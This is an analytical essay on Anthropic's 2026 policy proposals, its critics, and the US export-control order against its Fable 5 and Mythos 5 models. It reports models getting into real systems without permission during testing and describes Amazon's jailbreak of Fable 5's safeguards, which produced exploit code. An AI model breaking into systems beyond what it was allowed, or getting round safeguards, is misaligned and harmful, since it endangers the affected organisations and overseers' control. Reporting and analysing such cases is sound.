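- Dean Ball, a former White House technology adviser, wrote that "secret sabotage" greatly strengthened the argument that AI safety was "hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs".
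- Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would still use its best model for its own AI research while hindering others, so AI would keep advancing and power would become more concentrated.
- Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, wrote that concentrating these abilities slows scientific progress and does more harm than good.

Anthropic reversed the secrecy within two days and apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". Flagged requests would now go visibly to Claude Opus 4.8, like those about hacking and biology. In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced, the company said a visible safeguard needs more work to be robust because users can reword a request until it gets through, while a hidden one could be narrower and ready sooner. By this account, Anthropic hid the safeguard so it could launch early, which is unflattering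 but different from wanting to cripple rivals.

The restriction remained. Willison welcomed the notice but wanted Anthropic to drop the whole category. Andrew Ng, whose former team at Google published the transformer design behind models like Claude, accepted limits on hacking and biological weapons but not this one. He asked people to imagine Microsoft forbidding customers to write competing software with its tools. He thought Anthropic was using safety arguments to hinder potential competitors after benefiting from research that others had shared freely.

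Anthropic's stated reason is that faster AI development could be dangerous, particularly if its models help other developers build systems as risky as its own "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards". It had raised this concern in its February risk report, four months before the launch, so the reason predates the protest. It also said it was uncertain how severe the risk was. Yet the system card mentions in the same passage that Anthropic's terms of service already forbid using Claude to develop competing models, and one heading calls the restrictions "competitive use safeguards".

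In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Mowshowitz thought both motives were probably present and both legitimate, and that the serious mistake was hiding the restriction. That seems right about the motives, but the safety motive only partly explains the design. The classifiers respond to the subject of a request, so they treat a rival with excellent safeguards the same as a reckless one. If careless developers were the only concern, Anthropic could have offered access to developers that passed a safety review, much as it planned to do for vetted biologists.

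Anthropic chose to restrict its own product, and the framework would neither have required nor prevented this. But the framework lists automated research and development among its four risks. Companies would have to report how they were reducing that risk, and stopping outsiders from using a strong model for AI research would count. A restriction that also protects a company's lead could therefore earn the company credit with the regulator. The framework partly guards against this by requiring risk reports to cover a company's substantially riskier internal models, so Anthropic would also have to account for its own use of them.

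### What would distinguish capture from sincere regulation

Anthropic's motives cannot settle the question, because almost any safety rule helps someone. A crash-test law, for example, helps an honest maker of safe cars. Even Sacks conceded that Anthropic might believe in its rules, but a sincere company can still propose rules that put its own interests before the public's.

A better approach is to ask whether each provision that helps Anthropic could be replaced by one that helps it less but protects the public equally well. If so, and the company resists the alternative, regulatory capture becomes the more likely explanation. If every alternative would leave people less safe, Anthropic's advantage is a side effect of protecting the public.

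The exemption for small companies does well by this standard, since Anthropic moved the revenue threshold to exempt more competitors. The sharp rise in cost at $500 million does less well, because duties could be phased in or evaluation fees tied to revenue with little loss of safety. Companies could share distillation reports only with the government, though they might then be slower to recognise an attack already tried on another company. For open models, the answer depends mainly on how dangerous they are, because nobody has a dependable way to keep safeguards on weights that anyone can alter.

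It also matters whether the rules could hurt Anthropic. An evaluator is most likely to find a significant risk in the most capable model on the market, which in June 2026 was Anthropic's. The power to delay a company's next release would therefore have threatened Anthropic at least as much as its rivals, provided that the rules it actually lobbied for kept that power. The draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress that autumn is a stricter test of whether they did than the June framework. Mowshowitz (2026) attacked the bill in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* after it leaked.

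## Critics who want more, or something different

Sacks and LeCun think Anthropic wants too much regulation. Other critics accept that AI could cause a catastrophe and think the company has asked for too little. Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging app Signal, and many union leaders worry most about the harm AI is already doing to workers and citizens, which Anthropic's safety proposal does little to address.

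### Stop AI and the offer to slow down

The Stop AI movement regards the companies' commitments as empty words, according to the AFP report in The Star. The report describes voluntary commitments, such as Anthropic's and OpenAI's talk of slowing down together, but does not mention the law that Anthropic proposed on 10 June.

The charge fits the talk of a slowdown quite well. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a set of company ratings published in July, notes that no company promised to move first and that the proposals didn't say what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide. A promise with so many conditions requires little of a company for now. A law with fines is harder to dismiss as mere talk, but only once a legislature passes it.

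### Models that only the company uses

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, considered Anthropic's policies a decent first step. But he worried that they may not cover models a company uses only internally, where he thinks most of the risk lies.

Two of the four dangers in Anthropic's framework, loss of control and automated research, can arise before a company sells anything. A laboratory has its newest model before anyone else does and can use it to help build the next one. Huamani (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* that both Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed cases that summer in which their models had got into real systems without permission. The companies were testing the models at the time, so restrictions on customers would not have helped.

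Anthropic's framework does give outsiders some view of how companies use their models internally. Risk reports would cover the riskier internal models, and the independent evaluator's access to a company's most capable models presumably extends to unreleased ones.

The powers to block models apply only to "deployment", a word Anthropic uses inconsistently. The rules on risk reports refer to models that a developer "deploys internally", but the definition of catastrophic risk lists "development, storage, use, or deployment", which suggests that use and deployment are different.

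If internal use counts as deployment, the agency could make a company restrict a dangerous internal model. Otherwise, the agency could delay the company's public releases when a risk report left the model out, but it could not make the company's staff stop using it. Either way, none of the remedies Anthropic listed would let the agency stop a company from training a model. Greenblatt's objection is therefore partly right, because outsiders would learn about internal models under the framework, but nobody may have the power to act on that information.

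The information could also arrive late. A company that started using a risky model internally just after publishing a report could wait almost six months to describe it, because it must publish a system card only when it releases a model for general use. The incident rules might not require earlier disclosure. If a model broke into another organisation's systems during a test, the break-in would count as a critical safety incident only if the model did catastrophic harm, injured someone or deceived its developer in a dangerous way. Anthropic disclosed its own models' break-ins, but its proposed definition probably would not have required it to.

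The Future of Life Institute found the same weakness in companies' voluntary practices. Only OpenAI disclosed how its outside testing related to internal use, and it said the testing finished only "after some period of broad internal use". A legislature could close most of the gap by defining deployment to include use by a company's own staff and requiring an assessment before that use begins. The assessment requirement would make companies wait before using their own best models.

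### The July safety ratings

Seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, graded nine AI companies for the institute. The institute gave the experts evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, drawn from public documents, news reports and a survey that five of the companies answered. Each expert graded only areas within their expertise, against fixed standards, and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute then averaged the grades.

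Anthropic came first with a C+, the same grade as in the previous edition. The three highest-ranked companies received these grades:

| Area | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| Current harms | B- | C | C |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C- |
| Information sharing | B+ | B- | B- |
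| **Overall** | **C+** | **C** | **C** |

"Existential safety" covers a company's plans for keeping control of AI systems that could threaten humanity. Anthropic tied for the highest grade with a D+, so the leading company on safety did poorly on the danger it talks about most. The experts also faulted it for having no independent audit, a gap its own framework would have exposed in June.

The experts found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause if their models approached dangerous thresholds. One wrote that Anthropic's retreat in its February policy revision had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". That may overstate Anthropic's influence, since the other companies were under the same competitive pressure and might have changed their policies anyway. The institute recommended that Anthropic reverse the change and replace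 its descriptive risk thresholds with numerical ones.

Russell went further in a comment that the Future of Life Institute published with the ratings. He said companies now planned to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". Anthropic's February policy leaves room for some risky releases, but the company defended Fable 5 by pointing to its safeguards instead.

The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, so the grades cover neither Fable 5 nor the proposed law. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* pointed out that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on advanced AI and that several of the experts on its panel share its concerns. The French company Mistral, which came last, objected that the method penalises open models, whose users can add their own safety controls. These are reasons to be cautious about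 the low grades overall, but they do not explain why a panel with these concerns would rank Anthropic first.

Another of the index's findings favours Anthropic. The institute concluded that reassurances about safety from the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match their companies' commercial conduct or positions on legislation. It did not include Anthropic in this criticism.

### Who writes the safety standards

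Anthropic's June proposal would not have prevented the February revision. It would require a company to follow its own safety framework and describe its process for changing it, but it sets no minimum for what commitments the framework must include. A company could therefore drop a pledge to pause, publish the new version and still comply.

In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) argued that no existing law and "no proposal on offer" required a company's safety practices to be adequate to the risks. This was ARI's main objection to the federal proposals then in circulation. Anthropic came close to proposing such a requirement, because one of its options would let an agency fine a company for deploying a model with poorly controlled risks. But Anthropic offered that only as a possible approach, and its firm recommendations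 mostly concern testing, publishing and telling the truth.

ARI wanted the government to set the standards and, at first, to do the independent checking itself, because no private evaluation industry existed yet. Approved private firms could gradually take over the checking, but the government would always keep the power to act if they failed. Anthropic suggested the opposite order, starting with outside evaluators and perhaps moving to a government agency later. Anthropic's optional limit on the agency would stop officials from acting on their own assessment of risk, which is incompatible with ARI's approach.

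ARI's passage on when federal rules should override state ones matches Anthropic's almost word for word, including the warning that obeying federal law should not create a "safe harbor" from state claims. ARI therefore seems more like an ally asking for a stronger version of the same law than an opponent of Anthropic's approach.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years training AI models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned in September and publicly attacked both companies, writing that they were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Coxon thought OpenAI's staff had not fully absorbed what was at stake. He said Anthropic's staff understood the risks well but were trying to reach superintelligence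 first because they believed no rival would act as responsibly.

That belief is close to the company's own defence of staying at the frontier. Coxon objected that it keeps careful people in the race. If the staff of several laboratories each consider themselves the most responsible, they cannot all be right, but each group has a reason to go faster.

Anthropic and OpenAI did not immediately respond to Huamani's requests for comment. Huamani noted that Anthropic had recently said it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". Within a week of the resignation, Amodei published his September essay calling for a slower pace, though the reporting does not connect the two.

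Two Anthropic employees answered Coxon publicly and agreed with much of what he said. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He also said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for making superintelligent systems safe and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team and was speaking for himself, wrote that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. He said researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior".

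Their replies make it hard to dismiss Coxon as a disgruntled former employee. They are also hard to reconcile with Amodei's later claim that good choices could make the risks very small, because Hubinger described a problem that nobody at the company yet knew how to solve. More than 1,300 employees of leading laboratories had already signed a letter in July asking for tools to slow automated AI development. Coxon urged researchers to "call for different conditions" rather than use the belief that the race would happen anyway as a reason to carry on. This was similar to Anthropic's official position, but he did not think that position justified working there in the meantime.

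### Harms that have already begun

Whittaker thinks the attention to future catastrophes is misplaced. The Star quoted her as saying that "the real danger is not in the future" but "in the present", through job losses, wider surveillance and more concentrated power. She was responding to the companies' warnings in general, and had held similar views for years. In 2023 she told the Thomson Reuters Foundation that the technology industry had too much influence over attempts to regulate AI. According to the Malay Mail (2023), she saw privacy laws and labour organising as the best remedies, and thought meaningful rules would come from demands by the people most at risk.

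Amodei discussed all three of Whittaker's subjects in his June essay and gave surveillance and civil liberties their own section. He warned that AI could analyse widely available information on a huge scale and infer "the innermost details of every citizen's life". He wanted to close the loophole that lets US agencies buy data people have shared with private companies. He also proposed banning fully autonomous weapons inside the United States and giving anyone facing government action access to AI as capable as the government's.

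These ideas overlap with Whittaker's concerns but are mainly about the state. Closing the loophole would stop agencies from buying the data, but companies could still collect it. That day, Anthropic also published detailed proposals on catastrophic risk and on jobs, but none on surveillance.

Amodei compared the danger of concentrated power to the East India Company, which took on many of the powers of a state, and worried that neither governments nor companies could safely have full control of AI. In an interview that Fortune (2026) reported in February, he had already said he was uneasy about how quickly power was concentrating in the industry. His remedies were the safety rules and internal checks such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Neither would limit how large or profitable an AI company could become, so the essay doesn't answer Whittaker's objection on this point.

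Her claim about job losses is the hardest to establish. Anthropic cited evidence that employment had grown more slowly for entry-level workers in the jobs most exposed to AI. But Fortune (2026) reported in July that Peter McCrory, an Anthropic economist, had reviewed 18 months of the company's economic research and did not see a significant effect in the United States. Semafor's article on Amodei's proposals called the picture "ambiguous", citing reports of small layoffs in China and a rise in American job openings. The evidence is stronger for concern about people starting their careers than for a claim of widespread losses.

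### What unions and labour economists wanted

On 9 June, the day Anthropic released Fable 5, union leaders were in Minneapolis for the convention of the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation. Under a banner reading "AI should work for us", they complained about software that monitors workers, digital copies of performers and discriminatory algorithms. Axios' *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections* (2026) reports that the convention easily passed a resolution telling politicians to choose between Big Tech and working people. The unions' demands were about AI in general rather than Anthropic's plan, but they are useful to compare with it.

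Unions mainly want a say in how employers use AI. The AFL-CIO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a statement of principles, asks that workers take part as companies develop and introduce the technology, and that they negotiate protections with their employers. Anthropic's Economic Policy Framework does not mention unions or collective bargaining, and it would leave employers to decide how to use AI. It proposes money, training and perhaps shares for workers, and tax credits for employers that keep staff and move them into new roles.

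The difference matters most for people who keep their jobs. Anthropic recognised that pay, job security and the quality of work could get worse without unemployment rising, and it wanted governments to track those changes, but it used the unemployment rate as the main trigger for stronger measures. A warehouse worker whose employer brings in software to monitor every movement could claim nothing under the plan, whereas a union contract could restrict the software.

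Liz Shuler, the AFL-CIO's president, was also sceptical of an idea resembling Anthropic's investment accounts. Semafor asked her about a separate proposal for AI companies to give shares to the government, with the returns distributed to the public. She said this was not "necessarily" the unions' vision of a better economy, and she doubted that President Trump's schemes of this kind would ever benefit workers. Her answer may partly reflect her distrust of Trump, but she also agreed that she cares more about how companies make their profits than about how the public shares them.

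Labour-policy researchers responded more directly to Anthropic's proposals. Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) noted that Anthropic was the first leading AI developer to publish an economic policy framework, but called the wider collection of ideas from politicians, scholars and companies "a soup, not a plan". It sorted possible responses into four kinds: "brakes" that slow automation, "steers" that guide the choices of employers and workers, "buffers" such as unemployment benefits, and "shifts" such as a shorter working week or wider ownership of AI wealth.

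Anthropic's framework includes measures of every kind, so it is broader than many of the ideas Brookings criticised. The main difference is that Anthropic would wait for about 10% unemployment before slowing the replacement of workers, while Brookings wanted to gain time before the damage was done. Brookings also pointed out that fewer than 6% of private-sector workers belong to a union, and that the jobs most exposed to AI are among the least unionised. Bargaining would therefore do little for many office workers unless unions organised them first.

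Economists disagreed about how much disruption to expect. Kathryn Anne Edwards, a labour economist, told Platformer in *An economist's case against the AI jobs-pocalypse* that she did not expect AI to create a permanently idle class, but wanted the government to repair the safety net anyway. Guggenheim (2026), in *AI & Tech Brief*, reported that Daron Acemoglu of MIT, who is sceptical of large claims about AI and productivity, thought AI would probably displace 10% of jobs within a decade. Both views support Anthropic's proposal to modernise unemployment insurance, which makes sense whether the disruption is mild or severe, though neither economist was reviewing Anthropic's plan.

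Press reaction was less generous, with Gizmodo joking in its headline that Anthropic had "a Concept of a Plan". The joke fairly describes the section on the worst scenario, where Anthropic listed options without choosing among them, but not the detailed measures for milder scenarios. Calls for workers' bargaining power also continued. As Anthropic prepared to sell shares in November, the Roosevelt Institute's *Giving Workers More Power to Bargain Over AI* (2026) promoted labour reforms to counter the industry's growing influence.

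### Who should set the pace

Dave Karpf objects to letting company leaders decide how fast AI should develop. He was answering Amodei's September essay rather than the June proposals. Unlike many critics, he thinks Amodei is sincere and has a conscience. But Karpf argues that commercial ambition easily distorts good intentions, and that Amodei would revise his proposals if they hindered Anthropic.

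Amodei had conceded part of this the year before. When Anderson Cooper asked who had elected him and Sam Altman, Amodei replied, "No one. Honestly, no one", according to Fortune (2025). He said he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few companies making such decisions, and that this was one reason he supported regulation.

Karpf's most specific criticism was of Amodei's plan to place outside evaluators inside AI companies. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, but Karpf replied that those supervisors are there because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. He also asked who would pay the evaluators, given that Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If they earned that much, the money would come from people invested in the company's success. If they earned a fifth as much for similar work, they would eventually apply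 for jobs at Anthropic. He expected the arrangement to resemble the one between the energy company Enron and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, which failed to stop Enron's fraud.

Anthropic's June framework addresses some of this. It would legally require outside evaluation, and it suggests a common fund for evaluators and waiting periods before they can take jobs in the industry. So Karpf's claim that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself does not fit the June proposal well. But a common fund would not necessarily match the companies' salaries, and evaluators who hope to work for a company later might still go easy on it. Such leniency would be most damaging if lawmakers also stopped the agency from acting on its own assessment of risk.

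Karpf preferred to start with powers the government already has. He cited Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who had argued that the commission could enforce existing rules much more aggressively and hold AI companies liable for the harm their products cause. This would not require a new law from Congress. It suits the present harms that worry Whittaker and the unions much better than it suits a catastrophe, when a penalty would come too late.

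## The government order that took the models offline

The Trump administration had already used an existing power against an AI company in June, though it was not a power Lina Khan had in mind. On 12 June, two days after Anthropic asked for a law that would let governments block dangerous models, the Commerce Department put Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under export controls, which require a company to get a licence before sending sensitive technology abroad. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone that night, and the public did not get Fable 5 back until 1 July. The US government had never before explicitly limited the release of a leading AI model, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026).

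### From Amazon's warning to the order

Officials were uneasy about Anthropic before Fable 5 came out. The administration had approved Anthropic's list of 111 organisations that were to get Mythos, many of them abroad. Anthropic then told officials that it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that Anthropic quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. Other reports named SK Telecom, which denied any link with China. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reported that the White House first threatened export controls at about this time, over access to Mythos by a foreign organisation with Chinese ties. Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* suggested that the order might have been "locked and loaded"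 before the launch.

The immediate trigger was a finding by Amazon, which had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic. While testing Fable 5, Amazon's researchers found a way past some of its safeguards, and the company told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call about something else, and they sent him to Bessent, the Treasury secretary. Jassy told Bessent about the jailbreak but stressed that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading laboratory's models. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

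Bessent, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and the White House chief of staff discussed the model with other officials on Friday morning. An Anthropic source told Axios that at 1 p.m. Washington time the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. Amodei joined three calls with senior officials that day. The deadline passed, and a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. Users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

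Lutnick's letter required a licence before Anthropic could make either model available to anyone abroad or to any foreign national in the United States. US export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as exporting it, which officials call a "deemed export". Anthropic therefore needed a licence to give access to a British employee of a New York bank, or to its own foreign staff. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it could comply only by cutting off everyone's access to the two models. Its other models stayed online.

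That result is unlikely to have surprised the officials, who had spent the afternoon asking for the models to be taken down altogether. The Economist, which Mowshowitz quotes in *The Once And Future Fable #2*, thought the government had used export controls as "a convenient way to target Anthropic".

Officials gave several reasons for the order, and each required a different remedy. In a letter seen by Reuters, Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026). *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said officials suspected a China-linked group had already accessed Mythos. In Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's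 most powerful AI* (2026), an official blamed the jailbreak but added that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security, perhaps in a few weeks. A patch could fix the jailbreak, but it would not remove a badly chosen Glasswing partner or give the government more time.

### Whether officials had asked for a delay

Some accounts suggest that Anthropic launched Fable 5 against the government's wishes. This seems to come from the first Axios report, in which the official said the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to "pause releasing" the models. Lawfare took this to mean that officials had asked Anthropic to delay the launch.

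The official was more likely describing Friday's calls. Axios placed the failed attempt after another company's warning about a jailbreak, and Jassy's warning reached the White House two days after the launch. Axios wrote the next day that officials had tried for hours on Friday to get Anthropic to "pull" the model. *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026), a Politico article, also described an effort to persuade the company to withdraw a model it had already released. In *The Once And Future Fable*, Mowshowitz noted the ambiguity and reached the same conclusion.

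A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government of the 9 June release date several times and heard no objection. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release. This is a stronger claim, and it comes only from Anthropic's side. The Axios and Politico reports provide no good evidence that officials asked for a delay before 9 June, but both say that officials wanted the model taken down on 12 June.

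The two sides describe that request differently. According to Cai and Haslett, whose article Mowshowitz quotes, Bessent told Amodei that he was making a "bad decision", and a senior White House official called the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours". A person close to Anthropic replied that nobody had begged or even asked, and that the company got a 90-minute deadline with no details of the threat. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a company source also said that Anthropic had never refused to fix anything.

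Both accounts could be partly true. Almost three hours passed between the end of the 90 minutes and the letter's arrival, which was enough time for extended pleading. But if officials opened with an ultimatum, Anthropic could reasonably have heard the rest as pressure. Amodei asked for more time and information and did not commit to withdrawing the model. Mowshowitz suspected that an explicit threat of export controls during the calls might have changed Amodei's answer.

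### How serious the jailbreak was

David Sacks, who was still advising the administration, set out the government's case on X. He wrote that Fable 5 was Mythos with guardrails, so if the guardrails failed, people who should not have Mythos's hacking abilities would get them. Anthropic had itself promoted the idea that Mythos was a cyberweapon, and he thought it had to patch any hole, "big or small". He found it strange that a company known for safety would call such a hole minor. A White House official told Cai and Haslett that officials had consulted the NSA about Amazon's findings and felt they had "proof".

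Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that Friday night, replied that the bypass was narrow. Amazon's researchers had used it to find a few minor, known software flaws, which other public models could find without a bypass. Nobody had shown Anthropic a universal jailbreak. The company warned that if every narrow bypass led to a recall, no leading developer could release a new model.

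On 30 June, Anthropic published more detail and disclosed that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Its first statement had left this out. The company gave the same task to other models, and Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws as Fable 5. Every model tested could write the same exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a much weaker model.

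If those tests are right, a foreign spy agency could use a Chinese model to get anything that the finding provided. But the tests cover only what Amazon's researchers got out of Fable 5, and Sacks was worried about what someone else might get with the same method.

Anthropic's answer to that worry depends on how it sets its classifiers. They block clearly harmful and ambiguous requests, plus a wide band of probably harmless ones that the company calls a safety margin. A jailbreak may get someone into this margin without bringing them close to the dangerous abilities, and Anthropic says every Fable 5 jailbreak reported by then was minor in this way.

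Outside evidence mostly supports the company. Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security and read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation, told Axios that the government's response was "way out of line" with the report's contents. She said the researchers had asked what any defender would ask. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter asking the government to reverse the order. Anthropic says the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, CAISI, examined the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. Officials may have had classified reasons for concern, but at least when the decision most needed defending, they did not publicly explain what the bypass allowed that GPT-5.5 did not.

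### How the models came back

Anthropic's senior technical staff were in Washington by Sunday 14 June. By Tuesday the talks had stalled with the controls still in place, according to Herrera and Nolan. They also relayed reports that officials wanted guardrails nobody could bypass, which many security experts think no developer can build. Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, took a larger part as the talks became more technical. One source told Axios that Brown could sit with government specialists and go line by line through how the models behaved under stress (*How the world's top AI models were revived*, 2026).

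On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic was still working with the government to restore Mythos 5 to the other Glasswing partners, including those abroad.

The government settled for much less than a model nobody could jailbreak. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report in more than 99% of cases, at the cost of flagging more harmless requests during ordinary programming. It also made four commitments:

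- to give the government earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas important to national security, and to their safeguards, so that officials can test both before a broad release;
- to tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse;
- to provide staff and computing power for joint research;
- to help develop a shared, voluntary security standard for the industry.

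It is unclear how far these were conditions for getting the models back. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reported that the Commerce Department dropped the licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. Anthropic described its list as a mixture of existing work and new proposals. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick wrote on X that the two weeks of work had ensured Fable's "alignment" with US interests, but that term is very vague.

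*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners. CEPA, a think tank, concluded that the export controls had turned the voluntary review in Trump's executive order into required oversight. One person familiar with the events had already told Axios that this was "a de-facto licensing regime", because companies would not dare to cross the White House.

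### Did Anthropic ask for this?

In *Did Anthropic Ask For This?*, the blogger SE Gyges (2026) compared the order with the passage on blocking models in Amodei's essay, and thought Anthropic had got exactly what it wanted. Amodei wanted the government to be able to block a model, and it had blocked one. He wanted a third-party assessment, and Amazon had supplied it. He limited the power to four risks, including hacking. He also wanted protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions, and Gyges replied that America already has courts for that.

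Gyges suspected that Anthropic had imagined such rules applying mainly to others, like open-source projects, academics and smaller companies. M.G. Siegler, a technology writer, similarly said Anthropic's complaint sounded like "regulation for thee, not for me", although he thought the company probably had a point about the order itself.

Anthropic replied in its Friday statement that it still believed the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a "statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It said the order did not meet those principles.

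Mowshowitz rejected the claim that Amodei had asked for the order. He compared it to telling someone who had complained that their house was cold that they could not object to somebody burning it down. Dean Ball, the former White House adviser who had attacked Fable 5's hidden restrictions days earlier, agreed that people can support regulation without supporting every form of it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, blamed Anthropic for raising the "regulatory temperature" in Washington but called the order "truly outrageous".

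Gyges is right that the essay asked for a broad power in a few sentences, and that officials are more likely to remember the power than the qualifications. But Gyges overlooks the framework Anthropic published with the essay. Gyges wrote that Anthropic had never, to the writer's knowledge, proposed protections for AI companies beyond the ordinary law. The framework included several, among them a duty to treat equally capable models alike and a quick way to challenge the agency. Gyges also conceded that the order was probably at least somewhat political or arbitrary, which Amodei had said the law must prevent.

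### The order compared with the framework

| | The order of 12 June | Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|---|
| **Legal basis** | The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | A new law written for AI models |
| **Outside assessment** | Amazon's report of a bypass | A published review by an evaluator with no financial interest in the developer |
| **Defined risks** | Hacking, and use by foreign military intelligence | Four listed risks, with a threshold of "significant risk" of catastrophe |
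| **Notice and reasons** | 90 minutes, by Anthropic's account, and no details | Four listed violations, judged largely from published documents |
| **Equal treatment** | Applied only to Anthropic's models | An optional duty to treat equally capable models alike |
| **Court review** | None before the order took effect | Options to make the agency sue first, or to give companies a quick appeal |

The legal basis was doubtful. The 2018 act lets the Commerce Department control emerging technologies essential to national security, and an export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used that power before. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor quoted by Elizabeth Nolan Brown in Reason, thought the legal framework was at least plausible on its face, because the act covers releasing technology to foreigners inside the country. But Anthropic's customers only send questions to a model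 running on computers that Anthropic controls, and other experts told Reuters that the export rules do not cover that kind of remote access. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground" and might also conflict with free-speech rulings that protect published computer code.

Amazon would not have qualified as an independent evaluator because of its stake in Anthropic, though the stake arguably made its warning more believable, since the warning hurt its investment. The bigger problem for Gyges's comparison is that Amazon had found one gap in the safeguards, while an evaluator under the framework would have had to judge whether the model, with all its safeguards working, posed a significant risk of catastrophe. Nothing either side has said about the report suggests that Amazon tried to answer that question.

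The order and the framework match fairly well on the kind of risk but differ on how serious it must be. Nobody in the government said publicly that Fable 5 could cause a catastrophe.

The government also kept its reasons private. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026) noted that the Commerce Department had published neither the order nor its legal basis. The department regularly sends chip companies private letters about particular customers who may be involved in weapons work, but it had never used one to cut off all foreigners worldwide. The need to act quickly in an emergency might excuse some of the secrecy, and the framework itself suggested temporary measures when a catastrophe is imminent. But officials heard from Jassy on Thursday and, by Anthropic's account, did not ask for Amodei until about noon on Friday.

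Whether the government treated Anthropic and its rivals equally is harder to judge, because the government and Anthropic were comparing different things. An official told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because none had passed the bar that Mythos set. Anthropic focused on what the bypass had actually produced, which GPT-5.5 could produce too. The government had a reason to single out Anthropic in June if the rule is about a model's full abilities, but not if it is about demonstrated harm. The later request to OpenAI suggests that the government applied the full-abilities standard to a rival as well.

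Anthropic's earlier fight with the Pentagon lends some support to Gyges's confidence in the courts. A federal judge had temporarily blocked the government from labelling the company a supply chain risk, finding "no legitimate basis" to infer that it might become a saboteur. But Anthropic got Fable 5 back online by negotiating, and a lawsuit helps a company less when an order takes effect within hours and customers can move to a competitor the next day.

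### Whether a law would have prevented it

In *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model*, Brown argued that the order looked like payback for the Pentagon dispute, partly because it treated the model as too dangerous for Britons and Canadians but apparently safe for Americans. She thought it naive to expect Congress to make such decisions objective, because a president who can block models will always be tempted to play favourites.

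There was evidence that personal and political feelings played a part in the decision. Axios reported that an administration official said of Anthropic, "They screwed us," and that officials resented the company's use of a security expert they regarded as a "radical Democrat". Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated on X that his department had thrown Anthropic out months before. Sacks denied that the decision was connected to that dispute.

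Anthropic's framework would have made this order much harder to issue, but it would not have protected the company from a hostile agency. An official could have lawfully used the missing outside reviews of Anthropic's risk report to keep Fable 5 off the market. An equal-treatment rule would help only if the agency also had to act against every other company missing a review. Brown's objection to the framework is therefore stronger than Anthropic's statement suggests, even though the alternative in June was a power with hardly any written limits.

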